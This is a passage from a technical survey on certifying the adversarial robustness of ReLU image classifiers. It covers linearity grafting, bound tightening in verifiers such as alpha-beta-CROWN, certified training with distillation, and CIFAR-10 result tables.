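A more drastic way to remove an unstable neuron is to replace its ReLU with a linear function, γz + ω, whose slope and intercept the network learns. Deleting the neuron is the special case where γ and ω are both zero. In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the ReLUs of selected neurons with linear functions in networks that were already adversarially trained. They reported gains of over 30% in certified robustness on CIFAR-10 without certified training, and exact verification of networks with 17 million parameters.

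They chose neurons that were often unstable and mattered little to the output. Han and Kim argue for replacing the neurons that matter most, because these also cause the largest errors in the relaxation. They score each neuron by the width of its interval times its largest weight into the next layer, |w| · (u − l), and replace the high-scoring ones, working backwards from the last layers. They also add a loss meant to keep the slope of the triangle's upper edge, u/(u − l), away from one half. This slope is near 0 for a neuron that is almost always off and near 1 for a neuron that is almost always on.

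They tested the methods on a CIFAR-10 network with 17 million parameters at 2/255. The verifier had five minutes per image and 1,000 images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Certified | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 89.56% | 74.06% | 0.20% | 17.32% |
| Original grafting | 78.65% | 62.17% | 9.40% | 9.21% |
| Grafting of influential neurons | 79.62% | 62.62% | 32.30% | 8.80% |
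| The same, with slope loss and sparser weights | 68.86% | 55.80% | 51.40% | 1.21% |

The second and third rows have almost the same share of unstable neurons, but certified accuracy is more than three times as high in the third. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters, not only their number. In the last row, over half of the images are certified, but clean accuracy is more than 20 points lower than with adversarial training.

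Han and Kim's method did not always give the highest certified accuracy. On MNIST at 0.1, it reached 81.8% with the slope loss, compared with 95.3% for the original grafting combined with the ReLU-stability loss. At 8/255, a smaller network trained with their method had 49.8% clean accuracy and 21.4% certified accuracy. That certified accuracy was much higher than the 4.7% reported for the original method but not much higher than the 2018 result.

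Han and Kim also state that replacing an unstable ReLU with a linear function of slope at most 1 can't raise the network's local Lipschitz constant, its steepest rate of change within the box. This seems too strong for the true constant, because two identical neurons with opposite output weights cancel, and replacing only one of them ends the cancellation. The statement is more plausible for the upper bounds that verifiers calculate, which often miss such cancellations. In Han and Kim's measurements, the estimated constant fell from 65.95 after adversarial training to 16.63 with their method.

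The same ideas work outside image classification. Engineers sometimes train a small ReLU network to approximate a complicated function, then search for the input with the best output, which requires solving the same kind of mixed-integer program as verification. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) penalises the width of the neurons' bounds, the number of unstable neurons, and the gap between the relaxed and exact answers at the training points. These penalties cut solution times by up to four orders of magnitude and kept the networks competitively accurate. Unlike certifying a classifier, which only requires showing that the correct class keeps its lead, this problem requires finding the best value itself.

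### Stabilising neurons during the search

Newer verifiers also reduce the number of unstable neurons without changing the network. Splitting one neuron limits the inputs that are still possible, which may stabilise others. In the two-neuron network with a budget of 0.35, both neurons are unstable because the first one's input can fall to −0.1 and the second one's can rise to 0.25. If the second neuron is off, x₂ is at most 0.5, so the first neuron's input is at least 0.15 and that neuron is always on. This leaves three of the four on/off combinations.

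Until recently, verifiers mostly calculated the bounds of the hidden neurons once, at the start, because recalculating them after every split was too slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) made it practical to update them after each split. The verifier already has a linear bound on each neuron in terms of the input, so a split gives a linear inequality that the input must satisfy. It shrinks the input box to the smallest one that still contains every input satisfying the inequality, then evaluates the stored linear bounds again over the smaller box. For one example network this took 0.3 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation. A slower variant gets tighter bounds by using the inequality directly instead of shrinking the box.

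The method reduced the number of cases by up to 96% on some benchmarks. It is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers.

Liao and colleagues used a different method for images that branch and bound can't decide. They run α,β-CROWN briefly, then solve many small mixed-integer programs, each treating a few important ReLUs exactly and relaxing the others. The solutions tighten the bounds one neuron at a time. On six networks not trained for verification, this reduced the share of undecided images from 20–58% to 8–15%, taking 46 to 417 seconds per image on average. The largest network had just over two million parameters.

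### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The best certified accuracies now come from certified training, which includes verification bounds in the training loss. The simplest version uses interval arithmetic to find a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class, then puts these bounds into the cross-entropy loss. The result is an upper bound on the worst loss in the box. Tighter relaxations have usually produced worse networks than interval arithmetic. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoother, more continuous loss from interval arithmetic.

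An upper bound on the worst loss is too pessimistic as a training target, while the loss at an attack's perturbation is a lower bound and too optimistic. Recent methods mix the two. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use

(1 − α) · KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x′) ) + α · (interval loss),

where x′ is an adversarial example for the network in training, the student. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's class probabilities at x′ are from those of an adversarially trained teacher at the clean image. In their tests on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, lowering α raised clean accuracy throughout. Certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

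The table gives results for CIFAR-10. All the networks except SortNet are ReLU networks with seven layers.

| Method | 2/255: clean | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss only | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| Attack loss mixed with interval loss | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| De Palma's distillation | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
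| Melis and colleagues' distillation | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, mixing in the attack loss raised certified accuracy by more than eight points and clean accuracy by 11 points. At 8/255, ReLU networks have gained only about half a point in total since the pure interval loss. De Palma's average over six runs there was 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of half a point either way, so the ranking of the ReLU methods at 8/255 means little.

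SortNet sorts groups of values instead of applying ReLUs, and its design guarantees that the output never changes by more than the input does. Its lead of about 4.5 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255 disappears at 2/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger budget.

### The price of a proof

Certified networks lose mainly clean accuracy. The student network of Melis and colleagues was 9.5 points less accurate than its teacher on clean images at 2/255, and almost 20 points less accurate at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, it was only 4.0 points less accurate at 2/255 and 5.3 points at 8/255. The teachers were practically impossible to certify. The verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma could certify 1.2% of 500 images for a teacher at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

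Better verifiers can't recover much of this loss. At 8/255, the student network of Melis and colleagues had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by at most 0.85 points. At 2/255 the gap was 3.3 points. The remaining weakness is mostly in the network itself. Narrow bounds probably require small weights and few neurons that switch, and these limits make the network fit the task less well.

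Network size and input resolution also limit these methods. Most of the certified-training results come from seven-layer networks. On 64-by-64 ImageNet images, De Palma's method had 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of only 1/255. Grafting reached a network with 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, after replacing many of the ReLUs. The adversarially trained ImageNet model with one billion parameters is about 60 times as large, but its robustness is not certified.

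Adversarial training makes the loss much more linear, but it doesn't make networks easier to certify. One reason is that gradients can stay stable even when many neurons switch, because the effects of the switches largely cancel. Suppose 1,000 unstable neurons can each change the output by 0.01. If the signs of these changes are random, the total change is typically about 0.3. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which gives a total of 10. The proof then fails for almost any image, even though there may be no allowed input that changes the output by nearly that much.

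The other reason is that measurements of approximate linearity are themselves attacks. Qin and colleagues use a gradient search to estimate γ, the gap between the loss and its linear prediction. The search can miss the worst point, so it gives a lower bound on γ, while a certificate needs an upper bound. With an upper bound, their inequality would limit the worst loss in the box and might certify the image. But to calculate one for a ReLU network, a verifier has to account for every neuron that might switch, which is why verification takes so much computation. A gradient that is only roughly right is often enough for an attacker to find one adversarial example, and training on such examples lowers the loss without needing a bound on it.
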